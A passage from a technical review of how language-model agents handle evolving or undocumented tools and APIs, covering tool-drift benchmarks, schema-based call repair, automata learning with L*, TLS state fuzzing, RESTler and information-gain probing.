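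After training, most of the remaining failures were of a different kind. In 42% of the sampled failures, the ToolEVO model kept calling new tools because it had overlooked or failed to retrieve the information it needed. Another 26% ended in a wrong answer after a series of successful calls.

These results depend on unusually helpful errors. A deprecation error in ToolQA-D explains the change and includes a sample call, as if a calendar server reported that `attendees` is now `guests` and showed a correct request. Few real services do this, since hardly any of the APIs that Yasmin and colleagues studied signalled a deprecation in the response. The test contains no retired tool that returns only a 404, so it is unknown how well ToolEVO would handle one.

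The unseen changes also resemble the training changes more than the paper suggests. It calls the two sets "completely different", but GPT-4 produced both, and both split the filter's conditions into numbered fields and require a set phrase before any code. Every model's prompt also includes instructions for what to do on discovering that a tool is deprecated, which hints that this might happen.

Collecting the training data requires questions with known answers. It also requires tools that are safe to call many times, as simulated trial and error does. ToolQA-D provides both the questions and the tools.

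### When the description is current

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on servers whose descriptions change along with the tools. They first surveyed real MCP servers by trying each week for three months to reach those listed on the hosting platform Smithery. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute most of the decline to incompatible changes, but neglect could produce the same errors.

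They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools each server started with and removed another 22.1%. These figures cover a server's whole published history, so they aren't comparable with the per-release rates for web APIs.

Many old versions no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated further changes to 123 current servers with 1,272 tools. Based on the survey, they defined 11 kinds of change at three levels:

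- **Tools:** adding, replacing, deleting or integrating tools.
- **Arguments:** adding arguments, changing their constraints, removing them or restructuring the interface.
- **Descriptions:** rewording the text about the tool, its arguments or both.

In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one kind of change and edited the server's code. It was told to keep existing functions working, and another model then tested the result. Agents attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of changes and again after five. A typical task put about 26 tools in the context and needed about four calls. A language model scored how fully the agent completed each task, on a scale from 1 to 10.

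| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

Nine of the 12 models did worse after five rounds. GPT-5.4 lost 13.7% of its score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 5%. The three models that didn't decline started with low or middling scores.

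The agents rarely made calls in the wrong form. Among three leading models, invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly, but mistakes in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it searched by city name and got the trains between all the stations in the two cities. When the changed description added that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked up one code per city, searched only between those two stations and missed the other trains. The new description was accurate, and the old call would still have worked.

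Adding a tool lowered the score the most, by 0.96 points on average, followed by integrating tools (0.90) and rewording a tool's description (0.81). Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13 points, probably because the changes were supposed to preserve what the server could do. The benchmark therefore gives little information about what happens when an agent loses a tool it needs.

More fundamentally, these results are a poor measure of adaptation. The agents start every task with no record of using the earlier version, so they have no earlier approach to change. Their scores may fall because the changed servers have more tools and longer descriptions, which make them harder to use. The tasks may also suit the original servers better, because Liu and colleagues used those servers to generate and screen them.

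In their test on real server versions, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on 86 tasks with the current versions and 6.63 with older ones. In the simulation, by contrast, newer versions lowered the score. A mismatch between the tasks and the server would explain both results.

After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's score had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24. Giving the agent more support recovered some of that loss. The score rose to 6.60 with a step for reflecting on its work, to 6.52 with explicit planning and to 6.71 with a memory.

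A benchmark needs more control over its changes to test what an agent does when it loses a capability. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, present a method for this called ProEvolve. It represents a service as a graph whose nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer's ID or an order number. The edges are relations between them or tools that lead from one to another. A model then proposes one of three kinds of change:

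- **Completion** adds a capability, such as a wishlist, along with the data and tools it requires.
- **Saturation** adds a shortcut. Finding everything a customer has bought might take several calls, and a new tool does it in one.
- **Deprecation** removes tools or data and can leave a workaround. If the address book is down for maintenance, the agent can ask the customer for the address.

Another model writes and tests the code for the new version. Li and colleagues turned one online shop into 200 versions with 3,000 tasks. Each task corresponds to a part of the graph that shows which data and tools it depends on, so a researcher can compare the tasks a change affects with those it doesn't. All the versions come from the same shop, which limits how far any result would apply to other services.

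The address-book case requires a different skill from handling a rename. No correct call exists, so the agent has to find another way to reach the goal instead of trying to fix the call by reading the description or the error more carefully.

### A current schema with outdated examples

Sometimes a description is only partly up to date. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave models schemas with renamed fields but left old examples in the accompanying text. For instance, the calendar's schema might list `guests` while its example still uses `attendees`. They also added unneeded tools with similar descriptions, but did not change what the original tools did.

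They then tested a repair method that needs no training. A program compares the model's call with the current schema. If the call is invalid, the model receives the list of errors, its failed call and the current fields, and tries once more. If the call doesn't name a tool, the model first chooses again from the available ones. The table shows the percentage of correct calls by Qwen3.5-9B on 200 requests from BFCL and 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, a benchmark of dialogues with several participants.

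| After the changes | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| Second attempt with the same prompt | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Second attempt after a warning and a list of tools | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| Second attempt with the schema errors | 81.3 | 79.5 |

Retrying alone hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from the specific error messages. In the main runs, the repair fixed 19 of the 22 DICE-BENCH calls and 33 of the 45 BFCL calls that the model had got right before the changes and wrong after them. It also fixed some calls that the model had got wrong from the start, so the total gain overstates the recovery from changes.

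Preventing errors worked about as well as repairing them. In a separate BFCL run, the researchers put a short summary of each tool's current fields in the first prompt. Accuracy after the changes was 81.0% with the summary and 64.0% without it. The remaining wrong calls all fitted the schema, so the checking program sent none back for repair.

The unneeded tools caused most of the drop in accuracy. On DICE-BENCH, adding one lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while the old examples lowered it by 1.3 and the renamed fields by 0.7. Liu and colleagues also found that added tools do the most harm. But each DICE-BENCH task originally had only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until another was added. One more tool might have little effect on an agent that already has 25.

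The method worked less well with other models. Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool's name, and the repair fixed only one of the 11 BFCL calls that the changes had broken. There was little to repair with GPT-4o-mini, because its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

All of this relies on a correct schema. If the calendar's schema still listed `attendees`, the checking program would approve the old call. If an agent had learned about `guests` from an error and the schema didn't allow extra fields, the program would reject the correct call and send the agent back to the old one.

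### Repairs that pass the available checks

A schema check tests only the form of a repaired call. Running the repair and inspecting the result is a stronger test, but it can miss mistakes too. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when models repair programs after a software upgrade. They didn't test live tool calls, but an agent that adjusts its calls to a changed tool faces a similar problem.

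Their 73 tasks involve documented changes in Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. Some changes cause an error, while others only alter the result. For example, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` might print `3` after the upgrade. After a model repairs the program, a check runs it on one or more typical inputs and compares the results with the old program's output and the task's requirements. The researchers then test the repair on hidden inputs to find out whether it is correct.

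In the main experiment, each repair was a choice among prewritten pieces of code, so Chen and colleagues could test every possible repair. The check on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. When they added one input that exercised the change described in the release note, the check accepted 6.5%. Neither version rejected more than about 1% of the correct repairs.

In the calendar example, one well-chosen input can expose a faulty repair. Suppose `duration_minutes` replaces `end_time`, and the agent calculates the duration by subtracting the start hour from the end hour and multiplying by 60. It gets the correct 60 minutes for a meeting from 10:00 to 11:00, but 120 instead of 90 for one from 10:30 to 12:00. A developer who checks only one-hour meetings that start on the hour would approve this repair. The changelog entry about minutes is a reason to test a meeting like the second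 one too.

A model can also write such inputs. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, the release note and the requirements but not the program. With up to three of the model's inputs, the check accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs. They had also asked the model to mark the inputs for which the old result no longer applied. Excluding those inputs raised the share of wrong repairs accepted to 15.7%, because the model had often marked the ones that revealed the change.

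The 41.0% figure depends on the code available to choose from. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the choice from 405 pieces of code to 1,491, the figure for typical inputs fell to 27.8%, mainly because many of the new wrong repairs were easy to spot. They then added wrong repairs that behaved exactly like the old program on typical inputs. On average, 16.8% of these also passed the check with the release-note input. Some had a limit that was slightly off, which a single input can miss because it tests only one point.

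In another experiment, the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing pieces of code. The table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted with typical inputs (%) | Accepted after adding the release-note input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3 | 48.1 |

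GPT-5.6-luna made the fewest mistakes, but they were the hardest to catch. Fifteen of its wrong programs passed the typical inputs and the tests it wrote itself, and the release-note input exposed only four of them. This is weak evidence because there were so few programs, but it suggests that the mistakes a better model still makes may be the ones that simple checks miss.

Chen and colleagues could get the expected results by running the old program on the old software. An agent that uses a web tool can do something similar only while the provider keeps the old version running. In seven of the 73 tasks, the right decision was to release no repair, because every available one was wrong.

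The example closest to tool use comes from the group's earlier work on APIFlow-Bench, a benchmark of API tasks. In three of six sampled tasks, the agent reused an old access token when it was supposed to log in again and get a new one. The simulated server accepted the old token, the main request succeeded and every required field could be filled in, but the benchmark's stricter validator rejected all three repairs. On a real service, the same call would fail if the old token had expired, as it might have.

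## Inferring an unknown system from its inputs and outputs

Software engineers were working out how undocumented programs behave long before language models called tools. Passive inference builds a description of a program from records of calls that other people or programs made, while in active inference the learner chooses the calls and learns from the responses. Passive inference can't damage anything, but it only covers behavior that the recorded calls happened to trigger.

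### Learning from recorded calls

Programs that use an interface usually follow its rules, so a record of their calls contains evidence of those rules. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced specification mining, which extracts the rules from such records. The result is a state machine, a model in which each call moves the system from one state to another and the current state determines which calls may come next.

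Their example is the set of functions a server program uses to accept network connections. It calls `socket` to create a connection point, `bind` and `listen` to prepare it, `accept` for each client and `close` at the end. The miner finds this order in four steps:

1. A tracer records each call with its arguments and its return value.
2. An analysis links calls that share a value. If `socket` returned 7 and a later `bind` received 7, the second call depends on the first.
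3. The miner cuts the record into small groups of linked calls and replaces specific values with standard names, so that connection 7 and connection 10 look alike.
4. A learning program builds a state machine that can produce these groups, and the miner removes the transitions that rarely occur.

The last step assumes that common behaviour is usually correct, so it removes occasional bugs in the recorded programs, but also rare correct behaviour.

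Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a system that manages windows on a screen. One X11 rule for copying and pasting is that a program that claims the user's selected text must pass along the time of the event that led to the claim. The miner couldn't find this rule from all the recordings together, because there were few of them and several broke the rule. So an expert started with one recording, checked the rule mined from it, and used that rule to test the next program.

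The final state machine had six states and closely matched the rule in the X11 manual. Five of the 16 programs violated it. Two had bugs, and the other three used the selection for another purpose, which the manual should have mentioned. The method let the expert skip only four of the 16 recordings.

More recordings don't fully solve the problem. If every recorded session creates between one and five calendar events, the recordings are equally consistent with a limit of five and with no limit at all. Ammons and colleagues cite a proof by E. Mark Gold that no method can always settle on the right state machine from correct examples alone, even if it eventually sees every one.

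Daikon, another passive tool, looks for rules about values rather than the order of calls. It reports likely invariants, which are properties that probably hold at a certain point in a program. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, give examples such as a value that is constant, stays within a range or depends linearly on another value. From a log of calendar events, such a tool might infer that the end time equals the start time plus the duration. It might also infer that every meeting lasts between 30 and 60 minutes, because users habitually book meetings of that length. Both inferences fit the log, although only the first is a rule of the calendar.

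Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999) acknowledge in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* that accuracy depends on the quality and completeness of the test cases. Gabel and Su (2012) write in *Testing Mined Specifications* that false rules are a common problem for mining tools in general. One attempt to book a 90-minute meeting would answer the question about the calendar, but a passive tool can't make that attempt.

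### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a complete state machine by choosing which sequences of calls to try. It submits two kinds of query to a "teacher". In a membership query, it submits a sequence of calls, and the teacher answers whether the system accepts it. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete model, and the teacher either confirms that the model is right or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that the model gets wrong.

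Suppose a messaging service has two calls, `login` and `send`. It accepts `send` only after `login`, and logging in twice causes no error. The algorithm starts with only the names of the two calls. A sequence of calls scores 1 if every call succeeds and 0 if any fails.

L* records results in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of calls, and each column for a possible continuation. Each cell holds the result of running the row's sequence followed by the column's. Two sequences with identical rows appear to leave the service in the same state.

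The table has to pass two checks before the algorithm proposes a model. It is closed if adding one call to any listed sequence gives a row that is already in the list, so that every call leads to a known state. It is consistent if any two sequences with identical rows still have identical rows after the same extra call. For the messaging service, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. It starts with the empty sequence, which scores 1, and tries each call on its own. `login` scores 1 and `send` scores 0. No listed row has a 0, so the table isn't closed, and the algorithm adds `send` to the list. Any call after a failed `send` also gives 0, so the table is now closed.
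2. There are two different rows, so the first model has two states, one for sequences without a failure and one for sequences with a failure. In this model, `login` changes nothing and `send` always fails.
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample `login, send`, which succeeds. As *On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) explains, the algorithm adds the counterexample and all its prefixes, here `login`, to the list.
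4. The empty sequence and `login` have identical rows, but adding `send` gives 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the algorithm adds `send` as a column to separate the two states.
5. The table now has three different rows and passes both checks. The second equivalence query confirms the model.

The listed rows at the end are:

| Calls so far | Score with no further call | Score after another `send` |
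|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| `send` | 0 | 0 |
| `login` | 1 | 1 |
| `login, send` | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical, so sending a message leaves the service in the same logged-in state. The whole run requires scores for 14 sequences, including the empty one, and two equivalence queries.

The third state, "a call has failed", exists only because the scoring treats a failure as permanent. In the real service, a user can log in after a failed `send` and try again. A Mealy machine, which records the response to every call, would need just two states, logged out and logged in. *Introduction to Active Automata Learning from a Practical Perspective* describes Mealy machines as especially well suited to systems that react to inputs.

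### The number of queries

L* is efficient if the teacher can answer both kinds of query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives its running time as polynomial in *n*, the number of states in the smallest correct model, and *m*, the length of the longest counterexample. The time therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of these numbers.

Counting the cells of the table gives an explicit limit on the queries. Let *k* be the number of different calls. Every wrong model leads the algorithm to discover at least one new state, so there are at most *n* − 1 counterexamples and *n* equivalence queries. The counterexamples add at most *m* sequences each to the list, and closing the table adds at most *n* − 1 more to the initial empty sequence. The table also contains each listed sequence extended by each of the *k* calls. A new column always separates two states, so there are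 at most *n* columns. Together this gives

```
membership queries ≤ (k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n
```

For the messaging service, *k* is 2, *n* is 3 and *m* is 2, so the limit is 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. The actual number was much lower because many cells refer to the same sequence.

### Why trial calls can't rule out a surprise

A combination lock shows how much L* depends on the equivalence query. Suppose a service behaves unusually after exactly one sequence of *n* calls, where each call is one of two kinds. A model of it needs only *n* + 2 states, but each failed attempt rules out just one combination, so finding the right one can take 2^*n* − 1 attempts, or 1,048,575 for 20 calls. Confirming that no such combination exists would require trying all 1,048,576.

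In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) uses a password argument of this kind to show that no polynomial-time method can learn state machines from membership queries alone, even with a known limit on the number of states. With an equivalence query, the learner can get the lock's secret combination by proposing a model in which nothing unusual ever happens, because the teacher has to return the combination as the counterexample.

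A web service only responds to calls, so a learner can observe its output for a given input (a membership query) but can't ask it whether an inferred model is correct (an equivalence query). For example, if a calendar deletes its oldest event once it holds 10,000, no test on a nearly empty account would reveal this. Successful trial calls can therefore support a model of the calendar, but they can't prove that the model is complete.

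Random testing can replace the equivalence query if an approximate model is good enough. In place of the *i*-th equivalence query, the learner tests its current model on

```
q_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)
```

random examples, rounded up. Here ε is the largest acceptable share of examples that the model gets wrong, and δ is the acceptable probability of ending up with a worse model. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first check takes 369 examples and each later one about 69 more. Angluin shows that the probability of accepting a model with an error rate of ε or more is then below δ.

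The error rate in this guarantee depends on how the learner draws the examples. If the examples come from ordinary use of the calendar, the model can be 99% accurate and still be wrong about every account with 10,000 events.

### Recovering network protocols

A network protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two programs exchange. Protocol reverse engineering recovers those rules when the documentation is missing or unreliable. It must find both the format of each message and the order in which messages may come. Recorded traffic reveals some parts of the format. For example, if a number near the start of each message always equals the number of bytes after it, it is probably a length field.

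In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) describe how earlier researchers inferred the state machine of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from its observed traffic. Other researchers combined this approach with automatic learning of message formats and used the resulting model to generate test messages.

De Ruiter and Poll used active learning on nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. They already had the message formats from TLS's public documentation and wanted to learn which orders of messages each implementation accepts. Before two programs can exchange data over TLS, they perform a handshake, a series of messages in which they agree on encryption keys. An implementation that accepts these messages in the wrong order may skip a security check.

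De Ruiter and Poll used LearnLib, a software library with a modified version of L*. LearnLib needed a list of messages and a way to reset the implementation. The list for the main server tests had eight messages. They also wrote a test harness, a program that turned an abstract input such as "Finished" into a real message, with the necessary encryption, and translated the response back.

They approximated equivalence queries with the W-method, which tests the model on many generated sequences. The method is guaranteed to find any mistake if the real state machine has no more states than a chosen limit, which they set to two more than the number of states found so far. They also stopped extending a sequence once the server had closed the connection, since nothing new could happen after that. In a test of GnuTLS with a longer list of messages, this change reduced the number of test sequences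 from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over four hours to 27 minutes.

The table shows the main server results for five versions.

| Implementation | States | Membership queries | Sequences testing the model | Time (h:mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 0:45 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 0:09 |
| Java's TLS library 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 0:41 |
| miTLS 0.1.3 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 0:53 |
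| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8:16 |

In four of the five cases, checking the model took more than twice as many sequences as building it. RSA BSAFE for C took longest because it doesn't close the connection at the end, so the shortcut didn't help.

De Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations. Java's library let a client skip the message that announces the switch to encryption. The server then accepted the client's data unencrypted, but programs using the connection would still have treated it as secure. In OpenSSL, an extra copy of that message after the handshake made both directions use the same keys.

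GnuTLS had a flaw in how it handled heartbeats, which are messages that keep a connection open. If a heartbeat arrived during the handshake, the server erased its record of the earlier messages, which it needed to check for tampering. The flaw was hard to exploit because an attacker would have had to cause the same error on both sides at once. De Ruiter and Poll confirmed the repair by learning a model of a newer version. The new model had seven states instead of 12, and the extra path was gone.

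De Ruiter and Poll had to find the flaws themselves by checking the learned models for unexpected paths and deciding which ones were dangerous. Every implementation had a different state machine, but many of the differences were only in the error messages, which the TLS standard doesn't specify. An unfamiliar response is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

The method also has a version of the lock problem. De Ruiter and Poll note that it would miss a backdoor that opens after someone sends a particular message 100 times. Finding it would require a much higher limit on the number of states, and therefore many more tests.

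### RESTler and the order of web requests

Atlidakis and colleagues at Microsoft Research built RESTler, a fuzzer that works directly on web APIs. A fuzzer sends a system many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. RESTler needs only enough information about the order of requests to get past the first error, whereas L* is designed to build a complete model.

RESTler gets part of this order from the API's OpenAPI description. Suppose the calendar has three kinds of request:

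```
POST   /calendars                            returns a calendar ID
POST   /calendars/{calendar}/events          returns an event ID
DELETE /calendars/{calendar}/events/{event}
```

The second request needs a calendar ID that the first produces, and the third needs an event ID that the second produces. RESTler infers these producer-consumer relations and builds only sequences in which every consumer follows its producer. Only five of the 27 possible three-request sequences meet this condition. When RESTler runs a sequence, it takes the ID from one response and uses it in the next request. It chooses other values from a dictionary that the user can edit.

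RESTler then narrows the search further by learning which sequences to drop from the service's responses in particular states (*REST-ler*, 2018). If the service allows only one calendar per account, every sequence that creates two will fail, and RESTler can stop extending those sequences even if the description doesn't mention the limit.

Even valid sequences quickly become too numerous to try them all. *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) describes three search strategies that RESTler offers. The most thorough adds every compatible request to every existing sequence. A faster one adds each request to at most one existing sequence, so it may miss some combinations. The third picks a valid sequence at random and adds a random request.

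Inferring dependencies from a description is less reliable than the calendar example suggests. An OpenAPI document doesn't specify whether an ID in a response belongs to a calendar or an event, so RESTler has to infer this. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) found that the simple rules in RESTler and a similar tool, RestTestGen, are often inaccurate. They can miss real dependencies or produce false ones, such as linking two requests just because they need the same parameter.

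RESTler also detects only some failures. It flags a server error as a possible bug and saves the sequence for a person to examine. It would not log a bug when the lenient calendar ignores `attendees` and returns "accepted".

### Assumptions that real web services break

Researchers have repeatedly learned state machines from open-source TLS software, as Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*. Researchers can run such software on their own computers and restart it as often as necessary, but they have much less control over a commercial web service.

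L* has to begin every membership query from the same initial state. For a TLS server, opening a new connection is enough. On the calendar, deleting a test event may restore the stored data, but the invitation has already been sent. Some later algorithms avoid resets by making a sequence of calls whose responses reveal the system's current state. This helps when the service can return to its earlier states, but not when an action is permanent.

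The algorithm also assumes that the same sequence of inputs always gets the same response. It stores one result in each cell of its table, so a brief outage or a rate limit can lead it to infer a state that doesn't exist. De Ruiter and Poll had this problem with miTLS, whose responses sometimes arrived so late that they looked like replies to the next message. They solved it by waiting up to 1.5 seconds for each response, compared with 0.1 seconds for GnuTLS. Waiting longer wouldn't help with a shared calendar that other people edit during the experiment.

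The list of inputs must be small and complete. Eight abstract messages were enough for TLS, but a calendar call includes a title, a date, a time and other values, which can be combined in countless ways. Someone has to group these calls into a few types, such as "create an event with a guest". The learned model can't include any behavior that this grouping hides. If the harness always sends guests under `attendees`, the learned model will never show that the service accepts `guests`.

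Finally, L* assumes that the learner can make as many queries as it needs. Even miTLS, with only six states, required 909 sequences in total, most of them with several messages. A web service may charge for each call or block an account that makes too many. The service can also change before the learner has finished, so that some cells of the table describe the old version and others the new one.

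A developer can reduce these problems by using a separate test account that behaves like the real service and by learning only a small part of the interface. Learning a model of `login` and `send` takes 14 sequences, while a model of everything a messaging service can do might never be finished.

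## Choosing informative trial calls

The L* algorithm can need hundreds of calls, far more than an agent can make in the middle of a task. An agent limited to a few calls has to pick the ones most likely to resolve its uncertainty about how the tool works.

### Measuring what a call can reveal

Suppose an agent knows that the calendar tool takes a month number and a duration, but not whether months start at 0 or 1, or whether durations are in minutes or seconds. This leaves four hypotheses, which the agent considers equally likely. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. For equally likely hypotheses, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so four hypotheses give 2 bits and one gives 0.

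The expected information gain (EIG) of a call is the entropy before the call minus the expected entropy after it. *HESP* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates alerts, uses this formula:

```
EIG(a)   = H(p) − Σ_o P(o | a) × H(p(· | o, a))
P(o | a) = Σ_h p(h) × P(o | h, a)
```

Here *a* is the call, *o* is a possible response, *h* is a hypothesis, *p*(*h*) is the probability the agent gives it, and H is the entropy. The sum weights the uncertainty left after each response by how likely that response is.

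Say the agent creates a test event at 10:00 with month 3 and duration 60. The lenient server replies "accepted" under all four hypotheses, so the entropy stays at 2 bits and the call yields 0 bits. If the agent then reads the event back and the calendar shows ordinary dates and times, each hypothesis predicts a different result:

| | Duration in minutes | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Months start at 0 | April, 10:00–11:00 | April, 10:00–10:01 |
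| Months start at 1 | March, 10:00–11:00 | March, 10:00–10:01 |

The write and the read-back together yield 2 bits of information. But if the calendar returns only the stored numbers, 3 and 60, the read-back doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses either.

The values in the call matter too. A server that checks ranges rejects month 12 if months run from 0 to 11 and accepts it otherwise. Either result rules out half the hypotheses, so the call yields 1 bit without a read-back. If the server also rejects meetings longer than a day, the agent might test both questions at once with month 12 and a duration of 7,200. The server accepts this call only if months start at 1 and durations are in seconds. A bare error leaves three hypotheses, so the expected gain is 2 − ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 0.81 bits, which is less than testing the month alone would yield. If the error named every faulty argument,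 the same call would yield 2 bits.

The controller in *HESP* divides each probe's expected gain by its cost and runs the one with the highest ratio, whatever the model proposed. For a calendar tool, the cost would have to include side effects such as sending an invitation. There is some evidence that choosing probes by expected gain helps. In a side comparison in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), choosing experiments by either of two measures of information gain led to smaller final errors than choosing them at random on two benchmarks.

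The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list, so it leaves out one benefit of a detailed response, which is that it can reveal that the list is incomplete. If the calendar counts durations in quarter hours, for example, the read-back would show a meeting that ends at 01:00 the next day, and the agent would know that it had missed a hypothesis. The call with month 12 could never show that.

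Real tasks rarely come with a list of hypotheses. To count useful trials for ToolCompass, the training method described earlier, Fang and colleagues had a model judge whether each call had returned new information relevant to the task. The judge saw the tool descriptions and the history but not what happened later. Its labels matched the final human labels on 86% of 200 calls. This method assesses a call after it returns, whereas expected information gain is estimated beforehand, so an agent can use it to choose which call to make.

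### Reverse-engineering black boxes

Language models don't normally calculate expected information gain, so researchers have to test how good their choices are. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared what models learn about a hidden rule from examples they are given and from queries they choose. The main experiments used three kinds of black box:

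- 100 short programs that process a list of numbers, for example by returning the third item.
- 46 formal languages, which are rules for generating strings, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- A formula from economics for how much a shopper values a basket of goods. The model learns which of two baskets the shopper prefers and has to work out the formula's parameters.

In the tests with given data, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples. The researchers compared it with Bayesian learners, algorithms that start with a probability for each possible rule and update it after every example. GPT-4o scored higher at first on programs and languages, probably because of its prior knowledge, but its scores levelled off after about ten examples. The Bayesian learners kept improving, so the gap widened for all three kinds of box. The Bayesian learners are a demanding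 standard because each was designed for one kind of box and its set of possible rules included the right one.

In the other condition, GPT-4o started with ten examples and then had up to 50 rounds. In each round it could query the box, test a prediction or stop. It did better than when it was only given data, and it kept improving as it made more queries, but it still did worse than the Bayesian learners.

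In the formal languages, the given examples were all valid strings, but a model that chooses its own strings to test can also learn what the rule excludes. One rule produced some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o tried `AABBBCCCC` and `ABCCCC`, which the box rejected, and then `AABBCCCC`, which it accepted. Those three answers were enough for GPT-4o to state the rule.

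The results of these queries were much less useful to other learners. When Geng and colleagues gave them to a fresh copy of GPT-4o as ordinary examples, it did worse than the copy that had made the queries. Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with GPT-4o's data as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries. The Bayesian learners didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's data either.

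Geng and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from testing and refining its own beliefs. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that the recipients got the data without the analysis GPT-4o had written along the way. A developer who passes one agent's trial calls to another should probably include what each call was meant to test.

The researchers also examined 20 poor answers for each kind of box, all from the condition where the model was given data. In 17 of the 20 program cases, the model had made the rule too complicated. For example, GPT-4o said that the program that returns the third item of a list sorts the list first. The first example contradicts this, because the program returned 5 from a list that began 97, 53, 5, and 5 was the smallest number in it. In 16 of the 20 economic formula cases, the model had failed to use the data.

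Asking GPT-4o to analyse the results and state a hypothesis every five queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages. Asking it to write the hypothesis as Python code lowered the program score to 19.2.

Queries didn't help with a fourth kind of box, a board game with an unknown winning condition. Each query required a board position and a move, which may have made good tests too hard to construct. The boxes never changed or failed, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

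### Tools with scrambled names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tools that do change and fail. The benchmark simulates 28 tools, such as ones that read files, check network connections or list scheduled jobs. Each task needs four tools. In a typical task, the agent has to find an encrypted file, read it, decode it and decrypt it. The agent can take up to 100 actions per task, and an episode consists of five tasks in one continuous conversation.

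In the control condition, the tools have their ordinary names. In the scrambled condition, `read_file` might become `fn_32e7`, and the agent sees only a list of such names. The names of arguments and output fields and the words for success and failure are also meaningless. A call with the wrong arguments returns an error that lists the expected arguments and their types, such as `arg_0`, a string. The agent then knows how to call the tool but usually needs a second call to find out what it does. None of the 28 tools changes any data, so exploring is harmless.

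The researchers then added three difficulties:

- **Drift:** between tasks, seven of the 28 tools exchange names.
- **Random failures:** 15% of valid calls return a timeout. These don't count towards the limit on actions.
- **Time windows:** in some tasks, one of the calls starts a countdown of ten steps. If the agent doesn't submit its answer in time, the simulator resets the task and changes the intermediate values.

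The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a model solved all five tasks. Each model had 20 episodes per condition.

| Model | Names visible | Scrambled | With drift | With failures | With time windows | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
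| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean of all 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

Results varied widely around the mean. With scrambled names and no other difficulty, three models completed every episode, while nine completed at most 10%. Some models did poorly more because they gave up early than because they lacked skill. GPT-5.4, for example, failed in the scrambled conditions only by ending episodes early, never by running out of actions.

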